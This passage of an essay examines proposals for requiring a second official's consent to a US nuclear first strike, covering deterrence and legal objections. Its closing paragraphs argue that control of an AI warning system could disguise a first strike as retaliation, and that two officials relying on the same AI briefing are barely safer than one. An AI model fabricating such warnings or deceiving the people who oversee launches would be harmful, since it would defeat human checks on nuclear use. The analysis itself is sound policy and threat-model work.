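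In 2018, the law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts suggested that the secretary of defense should certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first is genuine, and that the attorney general should certify that it is legal. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed requiring the agreement of two officials in the presidential line of succession, such as the vice president and the speaker of the House. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would prohibit a first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized the strike.

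Adding people isn't enough, because it matters a great deal which officials they are. A president can dismiss the secretary of defense and the attorney general, and a usurper would have put loyal people in both posts. The speaker answers to the House and may belong to the other party. In Moscow in 1991, the two men besides Gorbachev who held nuclear briefcases both backed the coup against him.

Opponents worry about deterrence. The United States has long let its allies believe that it might use nuclear weapons first to save them from a conventional invasion, and an enemy might doubt that two or three politicians would agree in time. Some lawyers also argue that Congress can't divide the commander in chief's authority. Supporters can answer that a first strike comes before any nuclear attack, so there is usually time for a second opinion. If the president can't persuade one other senior official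 to start a nuclear war, the country is probably better off without the strike.

AI exposes a gap in this rule. A president who believed that missiles were on the way would count a launch as retaliation, and most versions would then require no consent. Whoever controlled the warning system could therefore make a first strike look like retaliation. Requiring consent until a nuclear weapon had exploded would close the gap, but it would mean giving up launch on warning.

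A second official also adds little protection if both people depend on the same AI. Suppose each has a 30% chance of noticing that a briefing is false, and either can stop the launch. If they work from independent sources, the chance that both are fooled is 49%. If they read the same briefing and always reach the same conclusion, the chance is 70%, the same as with one official.
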